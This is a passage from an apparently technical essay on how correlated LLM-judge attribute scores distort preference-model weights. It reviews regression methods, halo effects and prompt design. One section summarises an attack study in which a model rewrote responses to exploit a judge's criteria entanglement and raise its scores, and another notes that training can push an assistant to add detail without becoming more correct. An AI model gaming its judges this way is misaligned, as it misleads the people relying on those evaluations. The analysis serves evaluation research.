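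With unlimited data, the regression gives detail a weight of 0.41 and correctness 0.38. Because the correctness score captures only part of true correctness, the regression uses detail as a second, indirect measure of it. Both signs are positive and the variance inflation factor is only 2.0, so nothing in the output looks suspicious.

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate the problem with simulated data on ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise in hot weather. Over 120 days, the two correlate at 0.49, and controlling for the recorded temperature reduces this to −0.02. Controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, with a reliability of 0.4, leaves a correlation of 0.33. The spurious correlation remained statistically significant in 92% of 10,000 repetitions.

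Larger samples make such false findings more common, because they make any non-zero coefficient easier to detect. Westfall and Yarkoni calculate how often a test with a nominal error rate of 5% would wrongly credit an attribute that has no effect of its own. With 30,000 observations and modest correlations of 0.2, it does so 25% of the time if both measures have a reliability of 0.8, and 76% of the time if their reliability is 0.4. Preference datasets are often about this size.

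Two noisy measures of the same quality can both have significant coefficients in a regression. If each measure has a reliability of 0.8 and the underlying quality correlates at 0.5 with the outcome, both coefficients are significant more than 65% of the time with 300 observations, and the rate approaches 100% as the sample grows. Significant weights on both helpfulness and usefulness are therefore weak evidence that people value two separate things.

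Real data showed a similar pattern. Westfall and Yarkoni used two personality questionnaires, both completed by the same 604 adults, to predict 60 kinds of behaviour. In ordinary regressions, the two questionnaires' measures of extraversion often seemed to make separate contributions. In a model that allowed for measurement error, they almost never did.

Their calculations assume independent errors, which may not hold when one language model produces every score. Go and colleagues' judge always returns the same score for the same response, but that doesn't solve the problem, because a repeatable score can still be wrong.

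### What each fitting method does with duplicates

Fitting methods are easiest to compare when the same attribute is in the list twice. If the attribute's total weight should be 0.6, then weights of 0.6 and 0, 0.3 and 0.3, or 5.6 and −5 all give the same predictions, so without a penalty the data don't favour any one pair. *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (Tibshirani, 2012) points out that whenever least squares has more than one solution, some variable has a positive coefficient in one and a negative coefficient in another.

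Ridge regression penalizes the sum of the squared weights. For a fixed total weight, this sum is smallest when the weights are equal, so two copies of the same attribute each get half.

The lasso penalises absolute values instead. Weights of 0.6 and 0 have the same penalty as 0.3 and 0.3, so any split without a negative weight is equally good. *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* (Zou and Hastie, 2005) proves both results. Which attribute appears to matter then depends on the software's algorithm. In an example with 10 variables, Tibshirani found that one algorithm gave the fourth variable a weight of 0.497 and another gave it zero, though their predictions were identical. He also proves that two lasso solutions cannot give the same variable opposite signs.

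Exact ties should be rare in preference models. The lasso has a unique solution if no attribute is an exact linear function of the others, which is normally the case with thousands of pairs. But when attributes are near-duplicates, small chance variations in the sample can determine which one the lasso keeps. *Review and evaluation of penalised regression methods for risk prediction* describes a simulation with four predictors that all have real effects and correlate with one another at 0.8. The lasso can select a random subset of the four, which probably helps to explain why it predicted slightly worse than ridge.

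The lasso sometimes keeps both of two near-duplicates, although Zou and Hastie say that it tends to keep only one. In the glass study, two measures with a correlation of 0.99 both appeared in the lasso models with three, four, five and seven features. The models with two, eight and ten features kept only one of them.

Zou and Hastie designed the elastic net, which combines the two penalties, to keep related variables together. It can set weights to zero, as the lasso does, but it gives exact duplicates equal weights. For two attributes with correlation ρ and weights of the same sign, they prove that

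|b₁ − b₂| ≤ (S/λ₂) × √(2(1 − ρ))

where S is the sum of the absolute outcomes and λ₂ is the strength of the ridge part. (This is for the basic version, before a final rescaling.) The square root is 1 at a correlation of 0.5, 0.32 at 0.95 and 0.14 at 0.99. This is only an upper limit, so with a weak ridge penalty the weights can still be far apart.

The choice of method can determine whether a weight is positive or negative. The table below again uses detail and helpfulness, with correlations of 0.65, 0.80 and 0.85. Each method minimises half the mean squared error plus a penalty. The penalty is 0.05 times the sum of squared weights for ridge, 0.05 times the sum of absolute weights for the lasso, and the sum of the two for the basic elastic net.

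| Method | Weight on detail | Weight on helpfulness | Correlation of predictions with outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | −0.11 | 0.89 | 0.802 |
| Ridge | 0.07 | 0.67 | 0.796 |
| Lasso | 0 | 0.75 | 0.800 |
| Elastic net | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.797 |

Detail's weight is negative, positive or zero depending on the method, yet the methods predict almost equally well. The ridge penalty makes the weight positive because, as the penalty grows, the weights become proportional to the attributes' separate correlations with the outcome, which are both positive. A positive ridge weight may therefore be little evidence of how detail is related to the outcome when helpfulness is held fixed.

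Each penalty corresponds to a Bayesian prior, an assumption made before seeing the data about which weights are plausible. Zou and Hastie match ridge to a bell-shaped Gaussian prior, the lasso to a Laplace prior with a sharp peak at zero, and the elastic net to a compromise between the two. The fitted weights are the most probable ones given the prior and the data.

When two attributes are exact duplicates, the data provide no information about the difference between their weights, so beliefs about it come entirely from the prior. A Gaussian prior makes equal weights the most probable, but the data don't reduce the uncertainty about the difference, and reporting only the two equal weights omits that uncertainty. Under a Laplace prior, all splits of a given total into two nonnegative weights are equally probable.

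### How synonyms change the ranking

Ridge regression splits weight equally among identical attributes, so an attribute's weight depends on how many other names for it are in the list. *Genomic selection using regularized linear regression models* gives the rule that each of k identical predictors gets 1/k of the weight one would get alone.

Suppose clarity and factuality are uncorrelated, and a preference model fitted with a weak ridge penalty gives them weights of about 0.6 and 0.4, so clarity ranks first. If the developer adds "readability" and "easy to follow", and the judge always scores both the same as clarity, each of the three gets a weight of about 0.2. Factuality then ranks first, although the annotators' choices have not changed.

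Dilution can occur without a penalty and among scores that are not perfect synonyms. Suppose each quality has variance 1, and every score has an independent error of variance 0.2. With one score for each quality, least squares gives clarity a coefficient of 0.50 and factuality 0.33. If clarity instead has three scores, they correlate at 0.83 and each gets a coefficient of 0.19, while the coefficient for factuality stays at 0.33.

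But the combined weight of the synonyms rises from 0.50 to 0.56, because three noisy scores measure clarity better than one. A strong ridge penalty can make this increase larger, since splitting a weight among several copies reduces the penalty. If the ridge penalty is half the sum of squared weights, a single standardised attribute keeps half its least-squares weight, but three identical copies together keep three quarters. Adding synonyms can therefore make a quality look less important in a ranking while giving it more influence over the predictions.

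It is risky to compare individual weights between models with different attribute lists, such as Go and colleagues' 14 attributes and the 87 in *JudgeProfile*. An attribute may rank low only because its list includes several near-synonyms of it.

### Why accuracy gives no warning

Accuracy reflects only the weighted sum, not the individual weights. When Sharma, Liu and colleagues varied the ridge penalty over several orders of magnitude in the glass study, the weights changed chaotically but accuracy stayed nearly constant. They conclude that accuracy cannot be used to choose the penalty if the aim is to interpret the weights. Go and colleagues chose their penalty by cross-validation, which selects the penalty that predicts best.

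Held-out data from the same source as the training data don't solve the problem, because the attributes overlap in the same way in both. Sharma, Liu and colleagues note that physicists would consider predicting such data a weak form of prediction, and they separately test their models at other temperatures and time scales.

Conditions change when a developer uses a preference model to select responses or train an assistant. The earlier example model gave detail a weight of 0.41 and correctness 0.38, although people cared only about correctness. On responses like those in the training data, its predictions correlate at 0.73 with people's preferences. Training might then teach the assistant to add detail without becoming more correct, until detail and correctness are uncorrelated. If the spread of the scores and the judge's errors stay the same, the correlation between predictions and preferences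 falls to 0.45. A model that used only the same noisy correctness score would reach 0.67.

Picking the highest-scoring of many candidate responses can have a similar effect, because it favours responses whose detail scores are high for their level of correctness. New human labels on the selected responses could reveal a loss of accuracy that the original test set could not, but only if the overlap had changed. If the helpfulness and usefulness scores still measure the same quality with the same errors, a 3 to 1 split between them will still predict well.

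## How strongly judge scores correlate in practice

Published correlations between judge scores range from an average of 0.26 in a study of surgeons' remarks to between 0.82 and 0.99 in a grading study. For five attributes that all correlate equally with one another, raising the correlation from 0.3 to 0.9 raises each attribute's variance inflation factor (VIF) from 1.2 to 8.0. The published figures are hard to compare because some researchers correlate averages for whole models and others correlate the scores of single responses. A preference model instead uses score differences between two responses to the same prompt.

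### Near-identical criteria on Arena-Hard Auto

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) report some of the highest correlations in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*. They studied Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions that people had asked chatbots on the website Chatbot Arena. The judge compares a model's answer with one from a fixed baseline model, which was an early version of GPT-4 in the first experiment. It decides which answer is better, and by how much, on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then overall. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5-Turbo, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-32B served as judges, and each produced all six ratings in one pass. The researchers converted the ratings to scores from 1 to 5.

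For most pairs of criteria, the Spearman rank correlation, which measures how similarly two scores order the same items, averaged above 0.93 across the four judges. Feuer and colleagues call this "factor collapse", meaning that the judges failed to distinguish criteria with quite different definitions.

Two features of the design probably raised the correlations. The dozen or so models ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4, and an answer from OPT-125M will lose to GPT-4's on almost any criterion. The instructions also link correctness and conciseness by stating that short answers typically score higher on both, even though they tell the judge not to mix criteria.

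If the ordinary correlation between every pair of criteria were 0.93 across single comparisons, each of the five criteria would have a VIF of 11.5, and the standard error of its weight would be 3.4 times what it would be if the criteria were uncorrelated. But Feuer and colleagues do not say whether they correlated scores from single comparisons or average scores for each model.

### Verdicts that the criteria do not explain

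Feuer and colleagues also used the five criterion scores to predict the judge's overall verdict. They fitted a linear formula and one with squares and products of the scores, and kept the better fit. The unexplained variance in verdicts was 26% for GPT-4o-mini, 45% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 52% to 61% for QwQ-32B. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, it was 71% when the judge wrote out its reasoning and 87% to 90% when it did not.

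Scores on different criteria can be nearly identical and still leave much of the verdict unexplained. Suppose the five scores are copies of one another, and each correlates at 0.6 with the verdict. Together they explain 36% of the variance in the verdict (0.6²), the same as any one of them alone. The other 64% could come from qualities outside the rubric or from random variation in the verdicts.

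Some of it may also come from missing data. When the researchers could not extract a rating from the judge's output, they recorded a tie. This happened for 13% to 21% of DeepSeek-R1-32B's criterion ratings in the experiments without reasoning, but for only 0.06% of GPT-4o-mini's. If the overall verdict was readable in some of those cases, the artificial ties would have weakened the relationship between the verdict and the criteria.

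Feuer and colleagues interpret the unexplained variance as a failure to follow the rubric, but it may also arise because the judge is instructed to decide how much each criterion matters for the question at hand. A judge that followed this instruction would use different weights for a coding question and a request for advice, so one formula for all questions would fit its verdicts poorly. This explanation works only if scores on the criteria often differ within a single comparison, because changing the weights on five near-identical scores hardly changes their weighted average. It would therefore be more plausible if the correlations of 0.93 described model averages rather than scores from individual comparisons.

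### How averaging raises a correlation

In this invented example, three models each write two responses to the same prompt.

| Response | Correctness | Style |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, first | 1 | 3 |
| Model A, second | 3 | 1 |
| Model B, first | 2 | 4 |
| Model B, second | 4 | 2 |
| Model C, first | 3 | 5 |
| Model C, second | 5 | 3 |

The models average 2, 3 and 4 on both correctness and style, so the averages have a correlation of 1. Across the six individual responses, the correlation is −0.2.

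The same judge scores can produce a correlation of −1 or 1 between differences in correctness and differences in style, depending on how the responses are paired. If each pair consists of two responses by the same model, the more correct one always scores two points lower on style, and the correlation is −1. If the pairs instead match A's first response with C's first and A's second with C's second, C scores two points higher on both attributes each time, and the correlation is 1. A preference model fitted to the second set of pairs could not separate correctness from style.

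Averaging has this effect because it cancels whatever varies from one response to the next and leaves the differences between models, which can be a small part of the total variance. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) reports that differences between ten current frontier models made up 1.9% to 4.2% of the variance in judge scores on three of four question sets.

Suppose differences between models account for 3% of the variance in scores on each of two criteria, and models that are better on one criterion are better on the other to exactly the same degree. The remaining 97% varies independently from question to question, with a correlation of 0.2 between the two criteria. The correlation across single responses is then 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.2, or about 0.22. When each model's scores are averaged over 500 questions, the correlation across models is about 0.95.

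Feuer and colleagues' own results change in a similar way with aggregation. The linear formula explained between 7% and 70% of the variance in single verdicts, depending on the judge, but 99.8% of the variance in the benchmark's final ratings, which summarise each model's wins and losses in one number. They blame the rating method, which they say hides uncertainty in the judgements. Simply combining hundreds of noisy verdicts would also produce much of the improvement. (The more flexible formula explained 100%, but it has 21 coefficients, so it could fit the ratings of a dozen models perfectly whatever the scores were.)

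Averaging can also lower a correlation if models that are strong on one criterion tend to be weak on another. In *Evaluating LLMs' Effectiveness on Real-World Consumer Device Repair Questions* (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 mini scored six models' answers to 991 questions about broken phones, broken computers and lost data. Claude 4.6 did well on completeness but had the weakest safety results overall, often because it gave too little warning about hazards such as damaged batteries.

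The correlation between average scores is the wrong one for judging collinearity in a preference model, whether averaging raises or lowers it. The correlation across single comparisons on Arena-Hard Auto would be much more suitable, because each rating already compares two answers to one question. But one of the two answers always comes from the baseline model, whereas a preference dataset may pair responses of similar quality.

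### Tests of whether criteria are distinct

Feuer and colleagues supplement the correlations with three measures from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement. In a questionnaire, several questions, or items, might measure extraversion and several others anxiety. On Arena-Hard Auto, each benchmark question is an item, but the judge scores the answers to it on every criterion.

Cronbach's alpha measures whether the items for one criterion agree with one another:

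α = n/(n − 1) × (1 − ΣVar(X_j)/Var(ΣX_j))

Here n is the number of questions and X_j is the score on question j. If scores on different questions were uncorrelated, the variance of their total would equal the sum of their variances, and alpha would be zero. When models that do well on one question also do well on others, the total varies more and alpha rises towards 1. If the questions all have the same variance and their average correlation is r, alpha equals nr/(1 + (n − 1)r).

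With 500 questions, an average correlation of 0.03 gives an alpha of 0.94, so a high alpha is easy to reach. Alpha also doesn't measure whether two criteria differ. If the judge gave every answer the same score for style as for correctness, both criteria could still have an alpha of 0.94.

Alpha also depends on how much the responses differ in quality. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against lists of ten claims. The version of alpha for yes-or-no scores was 0.522 for the judge's decisions and 0.523 for the correct decisions. In simulations that fixed the judge's error rate at 4.7%, it ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how widely the answers varied in quality. Zhu accepts that Feuer and colleagues avoided this problem when comparing their four judges by using one benchmark for all of them. But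 a higher alpha still need not mean a more accurate judge, since clustered errors can raise it.

Cross-loading is a term from factor analysis, which models scores as mixtures of a few unobserved variables called factors. A loading shows how strongly a score depends on a factor. If criteria are distinct, each should load heavily on its own factor and lightly on the rest. Feuer and colleagues divide a criterion's loading on its own factor by its largest loading on any other, and treat a ratio of 1.5 as the borderline. Loadings of 0.8 and 0.4 give a ratio of 2, which is good separation, while 0.6 and 0.55 give 1.1. They found extensive cross-loading for most judges, with a similar pattern across judges. However, the loadings depend on the analyst's choice of rotation, because many sets of loadings fit the same correlations.

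The heterotrait-monotrait ratio (HTMT) compares correlations between criteria with correlations within them:

HTMT = r_ab / √(r_aa × r_bb)

The ratio's numerator is the average correlation between scores on criterion a and scores on criterion b across different questions. The denominator is based on the average correlation between different questions' scores on the same criterion. Suppose scores on different questions correlate at 0.30 for correctness, 0.25 for style and 0.26 between the two. The ratio is then 0.95, so a model's style score on one question predicts its correctness score on another almost as well as could be expected if the two criteria were the same. Researchers often treat values above 0.85 or 0.90 as a sign that two measures are not distinct.

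Nearly all the correlations in the HTMT are between answers to different questions, so they mainly reflect differences between models. In the earlier example with a 3% share, scores on different questions correlate at 0.03 both within and between criteria. The HTMT is therefore almost exactly 1, which would normally indicate that the criteria are not distinct, even though their correlation across single responses is only 0.22. A high HTMT is a good reason to doubt that models can be ranked separately on correctness and style, but it is much weaker evidence that a preference model would be unable to separate the two.

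### Correlations across single responses

Correlations across single texts can be much lower than those on Arena-Hard Auto. *A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback* (Kocielnik, Knudsen and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to score 4,210 remarks that surgeons made to trainees during operations, rating each on encouragement, urgency, actionability, timeliness, clarity and reflection. The average rank correlation, ignoring signs, was 0.26, and the highest was 0.63, between urgency and actionability.

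Kocielnik and colleagues also report variance inflation factors. The largest was 2.25 with GPT-4o as the judge, 3.29 with a Mistral model and 3.95 with a Qwen model. Collinearity would therefore multiply the standard error of the most affected weight by 1.5 with GPT-4o and by 2.0 with Qwen, even though both judges scored the same remarks on the same criteria.

The criteria overlap little partly because of how they were chosen. GPT-4o proposed many candidates, remarks were scored on them, and candidates that received similar scores were merged. The subject matter also reduces the overlap, because a remark can be urgent without being encouraging. It is harder to imagine a very helpful response that is incorrect and incoherent.

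### Halo in essay scores

Scores can correlate because good work tends to be good in several ways, or because a rater's overall impression affects every score, which is called the halo effect. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tried to measure the halo effect separately in a pre-registered study. Twelve judges scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam. They rated five competencies in a single call and repeated the whole exercise three times.

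The average correlation between competencies ranged from 0.48 to 0.79, depending on the judge. For the human scores that came with the essays, it was 0.64. If all the correlations for a given judge were equal, the VIFs would range from 1.6 to 3.9. The essay topic accounted for only 3.5% of the variance in total scores, so comparing pairs of randomly chosen essays on the same topic would probably give similar correlations.

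Sunkavalli then used a many-facet Rasch model to remove the part of the correlation that real differences in quality could explain. This statistical model predicts each score from the essay's quality, the judge's severity and the competency's difficulty. The residual is the actual score minus the prediction. If essays that a judge scores higher than predicted for grammar also tend to score higher than predicted for argument and organisation, the residuals are positively correlated. Residual halo is the average of these correlations over all pairs of competencies.

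The mean halo across the twelve judges was 0.264. Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had the lowest values, about 0.15, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the highest, 0.49. These numbers are unsuitable for a VIF calculation because collinearity depends on the whole correlation between scores, including the part that comes from real quality. A judge with no halo could still produce strongly correlated scores.

The planned comparison with people used English essays for which two trained raters had scored several traits. The human average was 0.148. The judges' figure was 0.116 higher, just over the 0.10 margin that Sunkavalli had set in advance, but the two figures came from different essays, languages and rubrics.

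He therefore had the judges score the English essays on the same traits and analysed their scores together with the human ones. The result reversed, with no judge showing more residual halo than the more halo-prone human rater on either set of essays. On one set, the judges' residual halo ranged from 0.07 to 0.36, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters. On the other, it ranged from 0.27 to 0.58, compared with 0.53 and 0.59 for the humans.

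The human scores were the same in both analyses, but their residual halo rose from 0.00–0.26 to 0.36–0.59. This is probably because two raters analysed alone largely determine the model's estimate of each essay's quality, so the estimate absorbs much of the impression they share. Adding the judges' scores changes that estimate and leaves more of the human raters' shared impression in the residuals. Sunkavalli warns that comparisons of halo between studies are uninterpretable if the rubric or statistical analysis differs. He also considers it unresolved whether judges show more halo than people, because he added the matched test only after seeing the first result.

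### Evidence from pairs of responses

Cao and colleagues collected attribute judgements that compare the responses within each pair, as a preference model requires. Much of their analysis concerns agreement between judges on the same attribute rather than correlation between attributes, but it gives some indication of which attributes follow a judge's overall preference.

The table shows how often two judges agreed about which response had more of an attribute, first in all pairs of responses and then only in pairs where the judges preferred different responses overall. It covers 19 judges and counts only cases in which neither judge changed its answer when the responses switched order.

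| Attribute | Agreement, all pairs | Agreement when overall choices differ |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 96.5% | 96.2% |
| Detail level | 95.5% | 94.2% |
| Coherence | 90.7% | 79.3% |
| Final-answer correctness | 91.4% | 66.4% |
| Factual accuracy | 85.2% | 64.3% |

Two judges with opposite overall preferences agreed 94% of the time on which response was more detailed, so they were not simply crediting their preferred response with more detail. They agreed only 64% of the time on which was more factually accurate, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Judgements of accuracy are therefore much more closely tied to overall preference than judgements of detail are. These figures don't show whether a judge prefers a response because it seems accurate or considers it accurate because it prefers it.

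This suggests that some attributes overlap more than others. Correctness and coherence may move together because both follow the judge's overall preference, while detail varies more independently. But the consistency requirement makes the judgements look less noisy. Across all 87 attributes, agreement between judges that made different overall choices was 85.9% with the requirement and 69.5% when Cao and colleagues used only one order.

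Counting inconsistent answers as zero also affects the correlations between attributes, because some attributes produce many more zeros than others. On average, the judges gave a definite answer for coherence in 59% of pairs and for factual accuracy in 42%. Suppose the two attributes always favour the same response when both have a definite answer, and each favours either response equally often. If every pair with a definite answer on accuracy also has one on coherence, their correlation is 0.84. If the zeros occur independently, it is 0.50.

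## Why the scores move together

Real quality, the halo effect and overlapping attribute definitions can all make judge scores correlate. When two definitions overlap, one flaw can properly lower both scores.

You can't tell from a high correlation alone which of the three causes is at work, but the cause greatly affects the weights. Suppose people value correctness twice as much as clarity, so the strength of their preference is 2 × correctness + 1 × clarity, and each quality has variance 1. In every row of the table below, the two scores correlate at 0.6, both have a variance inflation factor (VIF) of 1.56, and the number of pairs is unlimited.

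| Cause | How the scores arise | Weight on correctness | Weight on clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real correlation | Exact scores for qualities that correlate at 0.6 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Overlapping definitions | Unrelated qualities, but the clarity score is 0.6 × correctness + 0.8 × clarity | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Halo | Unrelated qualities, but the judge adds one impression, with variance 1.5, to both scores | 0.88 | −0.13 |

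With real correlation, the weights are right and the only cost is precision, which more pairs can buy back. With overlapping definitions, the weights are right for the scores as defined but will mislead anyone who goes by the attributes' names, because part of the credit for correctness now sits under clarity. Only new definitions can fix that. With halo, the shared error gives clarity a negative weight, which more pairs would not remove. (If the annotators shared the judge's impression, it would affect their choices too, and both weights would be higher.)

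### Damaging one quality at a time

One way to tell the causes apart is to change a single quality of a text and see which scores change. Hu, Gao and colleagues did this for natural language generation (NLG) in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024), mainly with GPT-3.5 as the judge. They had noticed that GPT-3.5's scores for the fluency, coherence, relevance and consistency of summaries mostly correlated with one another much more strongly than experts' scores did. Its explanations of fluency scores also referred to other criteria.

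They went through about 300 papers and defined 11 criteria, arranged as a tree. Grammaticality is part of fluency, for example, and non-contradiction is part of faithfulness. They then designed 18 kinds of damage, each meant to lower one criterion and any broader criterion that contains it. GPT-4 applied each kind to 1,000 texts (summaries, paraphrases and descriptions of tables). In one summary, Brian tells Josh that other brands of tablet are better than Apple. In the version with conflicting facts, Brian calls Apple the best brand, but the English is still good.

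The judge scored the original and the damaged text on one criterion at a time. Forty annotators checked a sample, with four judgements per item. When they had the detailed definitions, they agreed with the design about which criteria should score lower in 94.4% of cases. The table shows how far GPT-3.5's scores fell on average.

| Damage | Grammaticality | Fluency | Coherence | Non-contradiction | Non-hallucination |
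|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 3.65 | 3.27 | 1.16 | 1.22 | 0.48 |
| Conflicting facts | 2.78 | 2.80 | 2.91 | 3.68 | 3.41 |
| Unsupported details | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 1.18 | 2.17 |

The first row includes a clear case of overlapping definitions. Spelling mistakes lower fluency scores almost as much as they lower grammaticality scores. Fluency includes grammaticality, so even a perfect judge would produce this correlation.

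The second row is much closer to a halo effect. Conflicting facts lowered the grammaticality score by three quarters as much as they lowered the non-contradiction score, although the grammar was fine. Real correlation can't explain this, because only one quality was deliberately damaged, and the definitions give no reason for grammaticality to fall. Some other flaws spread less. Unsupported details had a modest effect on grammaticality, and replacing ordinary words with uncommon ones lowered simplicity by 0.80 and no other criterion by more than 0.20.

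Spillover of this size is enough to produce strong collinearity. In a hypothetical preference dataset, one response in each pair is damaged, half the time by conflicting facts and half the time by spelling mistakes. The damaged response is equally likely to come first or second. No pair contains both kinds of damage, so a judge without spillover would give uncorrelated score differences on grammaticality and non-contradiction. If the damaged responses' scores instead fell by exactly the averages in the table, the correlation would be 0.83 and the VIF 3.1.

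GPT-3.5 also missed some of the damage it should have caught. Changing the order of the sentences lowered its coherence score by only 0.15, while conflicting facts lowered it by 2.91. A weight fitted to that coherence score would reflect how people react to factual conflicts more than whether they like well-ordered text.

Better instructions helped very little. Hu and colleagues tried definitions at five levels of detail, and the judge behaved almost identically with all of them, though shorter definitions made its scores on different criteria more alike. The same oversensitivity to grammar and contradictions remained when they left the criterion blank, so they attributed it to the judge's default way of evaluating text. Telling the judge to rely only on the given criterion brought slight, unstable improvements. Having it list the relevant flaws before scoring, or check its evaluation afterwards,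 had no generally significant effect.

A stronger model did not solve the problem either. GPT-4, tested on a fifth of the texts, was better than GPT-3.5 at detecting the intended damage but worse at keeping its scores on unrelated criteria unchanged. Prometheus, a 13-billion-parameter model trained specifically for scoring, did worst on both counts.

All three judges are now several generations old. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) made small edits to scientific claims and tested whether seven newer judges detected overclaiming. Calibrated to ignore at least 90% of irrelevant edits, the judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of them but changed it on only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. They detected increases in a claim's scope better than increases in its certainty. The test has a single criterion, so it can't show whether a newer judge would still lower a grammar score because of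 a false statement.

### Criteria entanglement

In *Curse of Knowledge*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to exploit the halo effect. They use the term "criteria entanglement" for a judge's tendency to give similar scores on several criteria even when the response is weaker on some of them. They had DeepSeek-R1 rewrite creative writing and role-play dialogues to take advantage of this tendency, with limits on how much it could change. An attack succeeded if the score rose by at least 0.5 for creative writing or 10 for role-play, which uses a different scale. The table gives success rates, with the rate for unattacked responses as a baseline.

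| Judge | Writing, baseline | Writing, attacked | Role-play, baseline | Role-play, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.21 |

In creative writing, the attack added 14 to 26 percentage points over the baseline, and it most affected the two judges that reason before answering, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. In role-play, it added about 6 points on average, and GPT-4o-mini's rate fell.

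Li and colleagues attribute the lower role-play rates to the judge scoring each dimension independently in that task. That may be right, but the tasks also differ in other ways. The role-play judges subtract points for specific faults, while the creative-writing judges score more holistically, and the texts and thresholds for success are different. A rewrite might also have made some responses slightly better, so a rise in score doesn't necessarily mean the criteria became more correlated.

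The other experiment is more informative because it compares scoring all dimensions together with scoring them one at a time on the same task. It used role-play dialogues with up to 20 distinct faults, each tied to its own criterion. When the judge considered all the dimensions together, it never found more than about 15 faults, however many there were. Scoring one dimension at a time removed this limit, but the judge then reported one or two faults even in dialogues that had none.

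For a preference model, nonexistent faults reported by the judge are probably less harmful than a ceiling on the scores. If the judge reports about the same number of nonexistent faults in both responses, they largely cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. A ceiling shrinks the score difference between two bad responses, and the lost information can't be recovered.

### One prompt or several

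When a language model scores several attributes in one prompt, the scores it has already given become part of the text from which it produces the next one, so earlier scores can influence later ones. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) tested this by varying the position of coherence in a list of four criteria. The later GPT-3.5-Turbo scored coherence, the less its scores agreed with those of experts.

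Newer judges also score differently when the prompt includes earlier scores. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), seven of eight models gave lower scores when the prompt included information about a previous evaluation. The prompt also presented the text as a revision, which lowered some scores by itself, so the effect of the earlier score alone is unclear.

The most systematic test of criterion order is in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026). Six open-weight judges scored stories on six criteria and news summaries on four. The researchers rotated the list of criteria forwards and backwards, giving 12 orders for the stories and 8 for the summaries, so that each criterion appeared equally often in every position. They then tested whether each judge's score on each criterion depended on the criterion's position in the list.

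A criterion's position affected its score in 58 of 60 tests. The difference in score between a criterion's best and worst positions averaged between 0.21 and 0.53 points on a five-point scale, depending on the judge and dataset, and reached 0.80 for one criterion when Qwen3.5-9B scored the summaries. Averaging over different orders significantly improved agreement with human scores in 6 of the 12 combinations of judge and dataset, compared with averaging the same number of readings in one fixed order. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones.

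These are shifts in average scores, and a preference model is partly protected against them. If being listed last lowers every response's coherence score by 0.5 points, the loss cancels in the score difference, provided that both responses were scored with the criteria in the same order. Shuffling the order separately for each response would turn the shift into noise. Shifts matter for collinearity when they depend on the response, as when a low correctness score lowers the style score that follows it. How often that happens can't be determined from an average shift.

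Feuer and colleagues made a more direct comparison on Arena-Hard Auto by also having correctness, conciseness and style each scored in isolation. The scores changed dramatically, but the model rankings stayed largely the same, and they conclude that joint scoring did not cause the failures they found. That conclusion is reasonable for rankings. If the criteria rank the models almost identically when scored together, and each ranking barely changes when its criterion is scored alone, then the separate rankings must be almost identical too. But rankings are based on averages, so their stability is little evidence about how the scores correlate across individual responses.

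Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) ran a much larger comparison of current judges in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. They gave GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 5,003 human-labeled pairs of text and criterion. The texts came from nine sets, including learner essays, chatbot replies and chemistry answers. Each judge evaluated every pair twice, once with a separate request for each criterion and once with the whole rubric in one request.

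Neither method was clearly more accurate. Of the 27 comparisons (three judges on nine sets), only four showed a significant difference. With the whole rubric, Luna and Gemini each did about 6 points better on learner essays, but Luna did 5.3 points worse on answers to open-ended questions, and Gemini did 4.5 points worse on assistant replies in HelpSteer2, a dataset with human ratings of several attributes.

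The individual verdicts were less stable than the accuracy. Switching methods changed 24.3% of Luna's verdicts, 11.6% of Gemini's and 22.6% of DeepSeek's. Much of that is ordinary randomness, since repeating identical whole-rubric requests on a sample of the texts changed 13.8%, 7.4% and 12.1%. On the same sample, switching methods changed 3.5 to 10.3 percentage points more verdicts than repeating the request did. The two sets of runs were eight days apart, so an unannounced model update could account for some of the difference.

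Accuracy on each criterion is a poor test for halo effects. Suppose a judge is wrong about clarity in 20% of responses and about correctness in 20%. If the errors are independent, it is wrong about both in 4% of responses. If both errors always come from the same bad impression of a response, it is wrong about both in 20%. Its accuracy on each criterion is 80% either way, but the errors add to the correlation between the scores only in the second case.

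Separate requests raise the cost by less than they raise the number of calls. Rao and Callison-Burch made 4.9 times as many calls but paid only 1.82 times as much for Luna, 1.79 times for Gemini and 1.23 times for DeepSeek, largely because the judge has to write a verdict and an explanation for every criterion whichever method is used.

### What separate prompts leave in place

Scoring each criterion in a separate prompt prevents a judge from copying its other scores, but it doesn't fully remove the halo effect, because the judge can still form the same impression of the response each time. This seems to have happened in the perturbation tests, where GPT-3.5 was asked only about grammar but gave lower scores to text with factual errors.

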